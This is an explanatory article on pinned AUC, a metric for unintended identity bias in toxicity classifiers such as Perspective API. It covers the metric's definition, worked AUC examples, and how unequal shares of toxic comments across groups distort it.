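# Limitations of Pinned AUC as a Measure of Unintended Bias in Text Classifiers

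## Toxicity scores, unintended bias and the area under the ROC curve

Pinned AUC is a measure of bias in text classifiers, programs that sort pieces of writing into categories. It is used mainly with classifiers that detect toxic comments, which may mistake a harmless comment for abuse because it mentions gay people or Muslims. Each such group gets a single score, and a score that differs from the rest is supposed to show that the classifier handles comments about that group differently. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), a team at Google's Jigsaw unit, introduced the measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, later acknowledged in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the measure is not robust when the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments differs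 between groups. This flaw is a little surprising, because the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the older statistic that pinned AUC is named after, does not depend on that balance.

### Scores and what websites do with them

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Dixon and colleagues define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Human raters applied that definition to 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and the team trained a neural network to predict the raters' labels from the words alone.

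The score therefore predicts how readers will perceive a comment. Rieder and Skop (2021), who studied Jigsaw's public classifier, Perspective API, in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, stress that it expresses how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. An insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. Calibration is a separate matter, and concerns whether, for example, about 80% of the comments scored 0.8 really are toxic.

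Websites use the scores in two main ways. Some set a threshold and reject any comment that scores above it. A plugin for the commenting software Coral Talk works like this, with a default threshold of 0.8 according to the Coral Project's documentation. Others sort incoming comments by score, and human moderators decide what to do with them. Rieder and Skop describe Moderator, a tool Jigsaw developed with the *New York Times*, in which staff move sliders to act on whole batches of comments within a range of scores. It is also common to combine the two approaches. Some sites, for example, publish low-scoring comments unread and send the rest to a person. Jigsaw itself advises against fully automated moderation because such models will always make some mistakes.

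Perspective's toxicity scores have been widely used. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter language models' training text and 61 that used it to grade the models' output. They complain that researchers chose score thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

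### "I am a gay man"

Early versions of the Wikipedia model gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", the example Dixon and colleagues chose. Journalists also reported this problem. In the *Fortune* article *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, Roberts (2017) cited a finding by the technology site Engadget that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council list further false alarms from a naively trained model. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A removal threshold of 0.8 would remove the announcement but not the definition, though a moderator reviewing comments from highest to lowest score would still see the definition before most harmless comments.

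The cause lay in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Toxic comments made up 9.6% of a held-out test sample from the same source. If their share of the training data was similar, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A model that raises its score whenever the word appears will therefore predict the labels in such data better than a model that ignores it. "Queer" was also overrepresented, appearing in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, but "atheist" was not, at 0.09% and 0.10%.

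The problem also occurs outside Wikipedia. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain that toxic posts are rare in unfiltered data, no more than 3% of tweets by one estimate, so dataset builders search for them using keywords and known hostile topics. That search can itself associate harmless words with toxicity.

### Bias in the model, unfairness in the use

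Dixon and colleagues distinguish between intended and unintended bias. Every classifier has a bias that its makers want, and a toxicity model is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores. Its makers do not want it to discriminate between the groups that comments mention. Under their working definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. The definition concerns what a comment mentions rather than who wrote it, partly because sites seldom know who their commenters are.

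Unfairness is a harm to people, and it depends on how a site uses the scores. A model might score every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If the site removes everything above the threshold, it harms people who want to discuss topics where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the comments containing "gay" appear sooner and people who wrote about something else wait longer. If the site reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch all at once, the same model may harm no commenter.

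Measuring the model alone cannot establish that anyone was treated unfairly. Jigsaw's researchers still measured the model because they reasoned that reducing its bias should help across many possible uses. That makes sense for a company that provides scores but does not control how customers use them, though less obviously for a single site that knows how it uses the scores and could study the consequences directly.

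### Error rates and the threshold problem

Once a site sets a threshold, a classifier can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the fraction of non-toxic comments that score above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the fraction of toxic comments that do not. "I am a gay man" is non-toxic, so it is a false positive if its score exceeds the threshold.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) turned these rates into a definition of non-discrimination in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the true label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), Ŷ for the classifier's decision and A for the group. The classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ is independent of A once Y is known, which for two groups means

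Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires equal false positive rates when y = 0 and equal true positive rates when y = 1. Equal true positive rates also mean equal false negative rates, because the two rates add up to 1.

Equalised odds allows the share of toxic comments to differ between groups. Suppose that 30% of the comments mentioning one group are toxic, compared with 8% of all other comments. A perfect classifier flags 30% of the first set and 8% of the second. It violates demographic parity, a rival criterion that requires the same fraction of comments to be flagged in every group, but it satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in either set. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage of their definition. However, the definition assumes that the labels are correct. Borkan and colleagues, who use a closely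 related definition, acknowledge that this is a significant assumption and that reliable labels do not exist in every application. If raters label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a model that copies them will look unbiased.

The other difficulty is the threshold. Here are invented scores for eight non-toxic comments, four that mention some identity and four that do not:

- mentioning the identity: 0.30, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75
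- all others: 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.85

| Threshold | False positive rate, identity comments | False positive rate, other comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4/4 | 2/4 | +0.50 |
| 0.50 | 3/4 | 1/4 | +0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 |

An auditor who tests the model at a threshold of 0.5 finds a severe bias against the identity comments. With the same model and comments, the auditor finds no bias at 0.7 and a bias in the opposite direction at 0.8. The result at 0.7 doesn't help a site that sorts its comments for review, because three of the top four places in the queue go to harmless comments that mention the identity.

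Hardt and colleagues also define equalised odds for the score itself, rather than for a single decision made from it. A score satisfies this definition if it is independent of the group once the label is known, and equality then holds at every threshold. But the condition is pass-or-fail, and real models fail it to some degree, so a developer comparing two of them needs a number that measures the degree of failure without fixing a threshold first. Borkan and colleagues argue for such threshold-free measures because customers apply one model's scores at many thresholds or use them only for sorting. The argument is weaker for a site with a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, because only the errors at that threshold affect its commenters.

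### The ROC curve and AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The curve climbs from the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual way to summarize a classifier's performance without choosing a threshold. A classifier that separates the two classes perfectly has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5.

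The area under the ROC curve also equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, an interpretation that is easier to work with. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed this for diseased and healthy cases in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, written for radiologists. The result holds whatever the shapes of the two score distributions.

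Six invented scores are enough to check this by hand:

- toxic: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4
- non-toxic: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a toxic comment with a non-toxic one. The toxic comments at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three non-toxic comments, and the toxic comment at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.6. That makes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Calculating the area under the ROC curve gives the same result. As the threshold falls past 0.9 and 0.7, the true positive rate rises to 2/3 with no false positives. The non-toxic comment at 0.6 then raises the false positive rate to 1/3, the toxic comment at 0.4 raises the true positive rate to 1, and the last two non-toxic comments raise the false positive rate to 1. The area is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 8/9.

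A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the lowest-scoring toxic comment had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with the highest-scoring non-toxic one, and the AUC would have been 8.5/9.

The count of correctly ordered pairs, 8 in this example, is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one population tend to exceed those in another. With m toxic and n non-toxic comments,

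AUC = U / (m × n).

Hanley and McNeil, who credit the psychologist Bamber with linking the area under the ROC curve to the share of pairs ranked correctly, worked through one radiologist's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The radiologist correctly ranked 2,642 of the 2,958 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, counting each tie as half. That share, 0.893, exactly matched the area under the plotted curve.

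AUC depends only on the order of the scores, because U does. If all six scores in the example were halved, the AUC would still be 8/9, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove nothing. AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, so a site that removes them at a fixed threshold has to check the level of the scores by other means.

### Why the balance of classes drops out

Suppose we duplicate every toxic comment in the example, so that the test set has six toxic comments and three non-toxic ones. The number of pairs doubles from 9 to 18, and the number of correctly ordered pairs doubles from 8 to 16, so the AUC is still 8/9. In the formula, U and m both double, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ROC curve also stays the same, because each of its axes shows a rate within one class, and duplicating the toxic comments changes neither rate.

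Many familiar statistics, such as precision, lack this property. Precision is the fraction of flagged comments that are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three of the original six comments, two of them toxic, so its precision is 2/3. After the copying, it flags five comments, four of them toxic, and its precision rises to 4/5 although the model is no better. Borkan and colleagues value AUC for this robustness because the toxic share of real comments varies widely from one identity to the next.

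An AUC calculated from only a handful of toxic comments is still a noisy estimate. Even with their 109 scans, Hanley and McNeil calculated a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

The invariance depends on keeping the mixture of toxic scores the same, as copying every toxic comment does. Copying only the toxic comment at 0.4, which the model ranks badly, gives four toxic comments and 12 pairs, 10 of them correctly ordered. The AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.83, even though the model and its scores haven't changed.

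## How pinned AUC was defined and first tested

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, regardless of which groups they mention. Using it to measure bias therefore requires choosing which comments to compare. In a 2018 paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Dixon and colleagues used an invented example to show why the two obvious choices fail. They then tested their own choice, pinned AUC, on thirty trained classifiers.

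### Tall, average and short

In the example, a model scores comments that contain the word "tall", "average" or "short". It gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", whether or not they are toxic. A plot of the scores clearly shows the bias, but the AUC within each group is 0.93. The AUC for all comments combined is 0.79. Pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall", 0.84 for "average" and 0.79 for "short".

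A smaller version, with one toxic and one non-toxic comment per group, has few enough pairs to count. For both "tall" and "average", the toxic comment scores 0.4 and the non-toxic one 0.2. For "short", the toxic comment scores 0.8 and the non-toxic one 0.6. A pinned set is half subgroup and half background, so it combines three copies of a group's two comments with one copy of all six.

| Comments compared | Pairs of toxic and non-toxic | Pairs in the wrong order | AUC |
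|---|---|---|---|
| "short" alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| all three groups | 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| pinned set for "tall" | 36 | 5 | 0.86 |
| pinned set for "short" | 36 | 8 | 0.78 |

The AUC for "short" alone is perfect because it is computed only from comments in that group, and raising all their scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The shift does lower the combined AUC, because the harmless comment about "short" at 0.6 outranks the toxic comments at 0.4 in both other groups. But a model that was equally bad at recognising insults in every group could also get 0.78, so a developer could not tell from this single number for the whole test set that the problem was the word "short".

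Pinned AUC is calculated separately for each group but still compares the group with the rest. The word "short" appears in two thirds of the comments in the pinned set for "short" and one sixth of those in the set for "tall", so the badly ordered pairs are more common in the set for "short".

The figure for "tall" also falls below 1, although the model treats those comments no worse than comments about "average", because the background half contains comments about "short", which lower every group's result. A single pinned AUC therefore means little without other groups' values for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the model scores a group's comments too high or too low. If the model had scored the comments about "short" far too low instead of too high, the counts in the table would have been the same.

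### The formal definition

Write D for the full set of test comments, D_t for those containing the identity term t, and s for a sampling function. The pinned dataset and its AUC are

pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), where |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|

pAUC_t = AUC(pD_t)

The plus sign merges the two samples, and the condition on the right makes them equal in size. Dixon and colleagues describe this as pinning the subgroup to the underlying distribution of comments.

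The definition leaves open how to draw the background sample, so two auditors could follow the published formula and report different values for the same classifier. The paper's appendix discusses two choices. One is whether the subgroup's own comments may appear in the background half. In the six-comment example they do, and excluding them would lower pinned AUC from 0.86 to 0.81 for "tall" and from 0.78 to 0.75 for "short". The other is whether the sample keeps each group's proportion in D or represents every group equally, which matters when some groups appear far more often than others. The team built its own test set with equal numbers for each term, which made this second choice unnecessary, and left a full evaluation of the variants to future work.

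### Equality differences

With fifty identity terms there are fifty pinned AUCs, and the paper condenses them into a single figure. It does the same for the two error rates from the previous section:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|

Pinned AUC equality difference = Σ |AUC − pAUC_t|

Each sum runs over all the terms. FPR, FNR and AUC without a subscript are the values for the whole set of identity comments, and smaller sums mean more even performance across terms. The first two sums measure how far a model falls short of equalised odds, and they still need a threshold. The team used ordinary Wikipedia comments to set each model's threshold at the equal error rate, where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

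In the team's own three-group example, the pinned AUC sum of 0.10 does show that something is uneven, but all of it comes from the two groups whose scores were not shifted. "Tall" and "average" each contribute |0.79 − 0.84| = 0.05, while "short", the group with the shifted scores, contributes nothing because its pinned AUC happens to equal the combined AUC. This happens mostly because there are so few groups. If one group in fifty had shifted scores, it would barely change the combined AUC, and its own pinned AUC would be far below the combined value. Even so, a developer should check each group's pinned AUC before acting on the sum.

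Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, point out the more general weakness that the error-rate sums do not measure accuracy. A model that makes the same prediction for every comment scores a perfect zero on both. The pinned AUC sum has the same weakness, because giving every comment the same score creates only ties, which makes every AUC 0.5. None of the three sums is safe to report without a measure of overall performance.

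Other researchers later used both error-rate sums. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) applied them to template sentences, and *C2PO* (2025) applies them to large language models and adds the two together as "total bias". Each sum grows with the number of groups, so totals from studies with different lists of groups are not comparable.

### Thirty classifiers

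Besides a metric, the experiment tested a remedy, which was to add harmless text containing "gay" and the other overrepresented words until the share of toxic text among examples containing each word matched the share in the whole dataset.

Harmless comments of this kind were scarce. Zhang and colleagues later counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the released data, of which only about 370 were non-toxic. The team therefore added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic. Human raters checked 1,000 of these passages and judged 99.5% of them non-toxic. The team balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be shorter and the model was sensitive to length. They added 4,620 passages in total, equal to less than 4% of the original training data. Most were probably added for "gay", which would have needed about 3,500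 passages, ignoring length, to bring its toxic share down to 9.6%.

The team trained three kinds of model with the same neural network design:

- a baseline, on the 127,820 Wikipedia comments
- a mitigated model, on those comments and the 4,620 chosen passages
- a control, on those comments and 4,620 randomly selected passages from Wikipedia articles

The team used the control to check whether any extra encyclopedia text would help. The control passages were also about as long as the chosen ones, according to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the documentation of the research project behind the paper. Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The team therefore trained each kind of model ten times.

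For the test, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled each with one identity term after another. "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything" is a non-toxic template and "I hate all <IDENTITY>" is a toxic one. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The paper's text mentions 51 terms, but its plots show 50, and *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same team, also gives 50. The researchers used a separate sample of 31,866 real comments to check that the remedy had not harmed the model's ordinary performance.

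### Results

The published sums appear to combine all ten training runs. Every term has about the same number of sentences, so the overall false positive rate is close to the average of the fifty separate rates. For a single model, the distances from that average add up to at most about 25, when half the terms have a rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 1 (50 × 0.5 = 25). The paper reports 74.13 for the baseline, so the sum must cover more than one model. Zhang and colleagues support the ten-run reading, since they reprint the baseline's figures as 7.413 and 3.673, exactly a tenth of the originals, among results they describe as averages of ten runs.

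The pinned AUC sum of 6.37 is implausible for one model, though not impossible in the same way. The terms' pinned AUCs would have to differ from the overall AUC of about 0.95 by an average of 0.127. Since no AUC can exceed 1, nearly all of them would have to be far below the overall value, but the paper plots them on an axis from 0.8 to 1. Dividing each sum by ten runs and fifty terms gives the average difference between a term's value and the overall value, which is easier to interpret.

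| Equality difference | Baseline | Control | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, published sum | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False positive, average per term | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.106 |
| False negative, published sum | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| False negative, average per term | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.061 |
| Pinned AUC, published sum | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |
| Pinned AUC, average per term | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

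In the baseline, the false positive rate for a typical term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate. The remedy reduced this gap to about 11 points, an improvement that still left a lot of unevenness, as the team acknowledged. False negatives changed less, as one would expect, since the added passages were all non-toxic and meant to reduce false positives. The worry was that the model would become too lenient towards insults containing the same words, but there is no sign of this in the sums.

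The control did slightly worse than the baseline on all three measures, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. Mitigation barely changed performance on real Wikipedia comments, where the mean AUC was 0.960 for the baseline and 0.959 for the mitigated model. On the template sentences, the mean AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. The paper reports no significance tests, but the baseline's false positive sum differs from the mitigated model's by 21 and from the control's by less than 4.

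The experiment is weaker evidence for pinned AUC than for the remedy. All three sums rank the models in the same order, with the mitigated model best and the control worst, so someone looking only at false positives at one threshold would have chosen the same model. The experiment included no model whose bias showed up in pinned AUC but not in the error rates.

The size of the differences also depends on the formula. In a demonstration notebook, Conversation AI (2018) squared each term's distance before adding, and used three trained versions of each model instead of ten. The mitigated model again scored best, at 0.016 against 0.036 for the baseline. The control scored 0.076, more than twice the baseline, whereas in the paper it was only 7% worse than the baseline. Squaring gives extra weight to the terms with the largest gaps, and chance affects an average of three runs more than an average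 of ten.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the remedy on Civil Comments, a much larger collection from news sites, using a different kind of neural network and 15,249 added samples. On the same template sentences, the false positive sum, averaged over ten runs, fell from 3.09 to 0.18. The false negative sum went from 3.32 to 3.11, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They also tried weighting the training comments instead of adding text. A comment gets more weight when its label is unusual for the identity it mentions, so a harmless comment about gay people counts for more. On the Wikipedia data, this brought the false positive sum down to 4.80 per run, compared with 5.29 for the added passages. Rebalancing the training data therefore makes error rates on these templates more even with more than one dataset and model.

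### What template sentences can show

The template test isolates the effect of the identity word. If "I am a gay man" scores much higher than "I am a tall man", the identity word must be the cause, because nothing else in the sentence has changed. Real comments about gay people and about tall people also differ in topic, tone and length, any of which could cause a gap between their scores.

The test set also puts every term into the same toxic and non-toxic phrases, so every group has the same share of toxic comments. Zhang and colleagues proved that in such a test set, a model that satisfies equalised odds also flags the same fraction of every group's comments, and that its flags are equally reliable for every group. When toxic shares differ, these criteria generally conflict, and pinned AUC becomes distorted.

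A drawback of template tests is that people don't write comments by filling in templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the exact wording matters. They wrote 43 variants of five templates from a later version of Jigsaw's set, with much the same meaning. For instance, they changed "[NAME] is a [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" to "[NAME] can be described as a [ADJ] [IDENTITY]". They scored both versions with one language model trained on the Wikipedia comments. With the new wording, the false positive equality difference fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77.

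A 25% fall is nearly as large as the 29% fall that Dixon and colleagues achieved by retraining. The level of bias measured in such a test therefore depends partly on the phrases used, though their result still stands because they compared all their models on identical sentences. One template supplied about 95% of the original sentences in the rewording study and so dominated the totals. For another template, "Being [IDENTITY] is [ADJ]", false positives were more uneven than false negatives in the original wording but less uneven in the variants. Seshadri and colleagues did not calculate pinned AUC. It might be steadier, because a small change in a score can push a sentence across a threshold without changing its rank much, but their data cannot show whether it is.

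Results on other tasks are mixed. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, for gender bias with two sets of templates and detected bias with only one set. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), language models rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Rewording the template mainly changed how often one model, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer, and did not reveal a bias that the original template had hidden. When the rating scale was reversed, the model's refusals on intelligence rose from 10% to 61% for places that the prompt identified by coordinates.

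The test also has gaps because it relies on a list of words. A comment can attack or defend gay people without using any of them, but the test includes no such sentences. "White", "black" and "straight" always describe people in the templates, though they often don't in ordinary comments. Dixon and colleagues named words with several meanings as a task for future work.

The researchers compiled the list and used it both to choose the added passages and to build the test, so a good result shows only that the mitigation works for the words it targeted. "Feminist" and "atheist" appear in the paper's table of word frequencies but not among the 50 terms in its plots, so the experiment doesn't show how the mitigated model treats them.

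The project's documentation also describes a "fuzzed" test set that is closer to real language. A program takes real Wikipedia comments and replaces each identity term with another chosen at random from the list. A model that does much worse on the altered comments is probably relying on the identity terms themselves. The altered comments keep the variety of real writing, but a swap can produce nonsense or change whether a comment is insulting, and the test still covers only listed terms. By 2019, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had themselves concluded that synthetic data gives only a very limited view of how a model performs, and that realistic examples with broad coverage are hard to construct.

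## Why a group's share of toxic comments changes its pinned AUC

Half of a pinned set mentions the identity and half is background, but the definition does not fix the share of toxic comments in either half. This made no difference for the template sentences, because every identity term appeared in the same phrases. But real comments about some groups are toxic far more often than comments about others. These differences change a group's pinned AUC even when the model treats the group exactly as before. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan and colleagues warned that pinned AUC can obscure bias when nobody controls for them.

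In the six-comment example with "tall", "average" and "short", the pinned set for "short" had six background comments and six about "short", of which three were toxic and scored 0.8 and three were harmless and scored 0.6. Of its 36 pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments, 8 were in the wrong order, and in 6 of those a harmless comment from the "short" half scored higher than a toxic background comment at 0.4. If we replace one of the three harmless comments with a fourth toxic one, also at 0.8, the set has seven toxic and five non-toxic comments. These make 35 pairs, of which only 6 are in the wrong order, so pinned AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.83. The model still scores comments about "short" 0.4 higher than the others, but the set has fewer harmless comments about "short" that can rank above toxic background comments.

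The AUC changed because the mixture of scores within each class changed. The "short" half supplied 3 of the 6 non-toxic comments before the replacement and 2 of the 5 afterwards.

### Four kinds of pairs

Each pair in a pinned set has one toxic and one non-toxic comment, and each comment can come from the subgroup half or the background half, which gives four kinds of pairs. AUC is the fraction of all pairs in the right order, so it equals the average of the fractions for the four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* notes that AUC is linear over pairs of examples but not over the examples themselves, so it can't be broken down by single comments in the same way.

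The background half and the subgroup half each contain N comments. If p is the toxic share of the background and q is the toxic share of the subgroup, the background half has Np toxic and N(1 − p) non-toxic comments, and the subgroup half has Nq toxic and N(1 − q) non-toxic comments.

| Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | AUC for these pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | background | background AUC | N² p(1 − p) |
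| subgroup | subgroup | subgroup AUC | N² q(1 − q) |
| background | subgroup | BPSN AUC | N² p(1 − q) |
| subgroup | background | BNSP AUC | N² q(1 − p) |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments from the background, which leads to false positives. BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments about the group often score lower than harmless background comments, which leads to false negatives. The team later proposed both as separate metrics.

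The whole pinned set has N(p + q) toxic and N(2 − p − q) non-toxic comments, so the total number of pairs is N²(p + q)(2 − p − q). Dividing by that total cancels N² and leaves

pAUC = [p(1 − p) × background AUC + q(1 − q) × subgroup AUC + p(1 − q) × BPSN AUC + q(1 − p) × BNSP AUC] ÷ [(p + q)(2 − p − q)]

Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights depend only on the two toxic shares. The formula holds whether or not the background sample includes comments from the subgroup, as long as all the AUCs use the same background sample as the pinned set.

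The identity also holds outside toxicity and pinned sets. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, published a general version a few weeks before the Jigsaw team's report, in which the weight for any two groups is the first group's fraction of all positives multiplied by the second group's fraction of all negatives. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the law of total probability to derive the two-group case for models that predict patients' risk of disease. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove it for any number of groups. Their identity is the same as Kallus and Zhou's, although they describe it as the first formal decomposition of this kind that they know of.

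If the subgroup and the background have the same toxic share (p = q), each of the four products equals p(1 − p), and each weight is exactly 1/4. This is true whether the common share is 50% or 5%. The template sentences met this condition for every term, so the flaw does not affect the comparison of the thirty classifiers.

With equal shares, the formula reproduces the original figures for the six-comment example:

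- "short": (0.78 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.78
- "tall": (0.78 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.86

The four numbers in each line are the background, subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs.

When the shares differ, the two AUCs that compare the subgroup with the background no longer count equally. Dividing one weight by the other gives

BPSN weight ÷ BNSP weight = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the background's odds of toxicity (its ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments) divided by the subgroup's odds. If the subgroup's odds are four times the background's, false negatives count four times as much as false positives.

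The weights matter only if the four AUCs differ. If a model satisfies equalised odds for the score itself, subgroup and background comments with the same label have the same score distribution, so all four AUCs are equal and their average is the same with any weights. Unequal toxic shares therefore cannot make such a model look biased, but they distort the apparent size of a bias that exists.

### Applying the formula to the word "gay"

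We can apply the formula to two real models, using AUCs that the Jigsaw team published. TOXICITY@1 was the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, and TOXICITY@6 was a later version built with the mitigation described in the previous section. *Nuanced Metrics* reports that, on the template sentences containing "gay", TOXICITY@1 had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00. The model could tell insults containing "gay" from harmless ones, but it ranked many of the harmless ones above insults that used other identity terms.

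The published results for "gay" do not include the background AUC. A value of 0.95 is a reasonable assumption, because the baseline models in the original experiment averaged 0.952 on the same templates. The exact value matters little, because changing it by 0.02 changes pinned AUC by only 0.005 when the shares are equal.

When the "gay" sentences and the background have the same share of toxic comments, the four AUCs are weighted equally, and the pinned AUC is (0.95 + 0.98 + 0.57 + 1.00) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If two thirds of the "gay" sentences were toxic while the background stayed at one half, the weights would be 9/35 for the background AUC, 8/35 for the subgroup AUC, 6/35 for the BPSN AUC and 12/35 for the BNSP AUC. The BPSN weight would fall from 25% to 17%, and the predicted pinned AUC would rise to 0.909.

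Deleting sentences at random would produce exactly this imbalance. Half of the template sentences containing "gay" are toxic, so removing half of the harmless ones would leave a set that is two thirds toxic. The deletion would not change the four AUCs on average, so the whole rise from 0.875 to 0.909 would come from the weights. The same calculation works for the newer model:

| Model | Calculated pinned AUC, equal shares | Calculated pinned AUC, after deletion |
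|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY@1 | 0.875 | 0.909 |
| TOXICITY@6 | 0.960 | 0.973 |

The figures for TOXICITY@6 use its published AUCs for "gay" (1.00 within the subgroup, 0.84 for BPSN and 1.00 for BNSP). They also assume a background AUC of 1.00, in line with the model's high values for most other terms. Both models would appear less biased after the deletion, even though neither model changes.

The older model would gain 0.034 and the newer one 0.013, because the older model's much lower BPSN AUC has more effect on the average. A developer looking only at pinned AUC would measure a gap of 0.085 between the models before the deletion and 0.064 after it, and so would underestimate how much the mitigation helped.

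The deletion would not change which model looks better. Both models have the same weights because the test sentences are the same, and TOXICITY@6 is at least as good on each of the three published AUCs. A model that is better on all four components has a higher pinned AUC whatever the weights. The order of two models can reverse only if each is better on a different component. Suppose one model has a BPSN AUC of 0.80, another has a BNSP AUC of 0.90, and every other AUC is 1. If the background and the subgroup have the same share of toxic comments, the second model has the higher pinned AUC, 0.975 to 0.950. If 8% of the background and 28.4% of the subgroup are toxic, the first model has the higher pinned AUC, 0.98 to 0.96, although its false-positive bias is worse.

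A calculation for one term and one direction of imbalance doesn't show how often developers would pick the wrong model in practice. The imbalance is also fairly mild, since the deletion only doubles the odds of toxicity for "gay" relative to the background.

Invented score distributions show the same effect without depending on one word. Borkan and colleagues drew several. In drawing A, the model scores all comments about a group slightly too high, and the BPSN AUC falls only to 0.99. In B, the scores are so much too high that the BPSN AUC falls to 0.76, while the subgroup and BNSP AUCs stay at 1. Drawing C has the same shift as B but a higher proportion of toxic comments in the subgroup, and its BPSN AUC is also 0.76. If the background AUC is 1 as well, the pinned AUC for drawing B is 0.94 when the subgroup and background have equal shares of toxic comments. For a subgroup like C's, with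 80% toxic comments against 50% in the background, it would be 0.97.

### Groups that people attack often

In Civil Comments, the news-site collection, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. The odds of toxicity are therefore about 4.6 times as high in the subgroup as in the background, whereas they were twice as high in the deletion example.

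Putting these shares into the formula for TOXICITY@1 gives the following weights:

| | AUC | Weight, equal shares | Weight, shares in Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.95 | 25% | 12.4% |
| Subgroup | 0.98 | 25% | 34.1% |
| BPSN | 0.57 | 25% | 9.6% |
| BNSP | 1.00 | 25% | 43.9% |
| Pinned AUC | | 0.875 | 0.946 |

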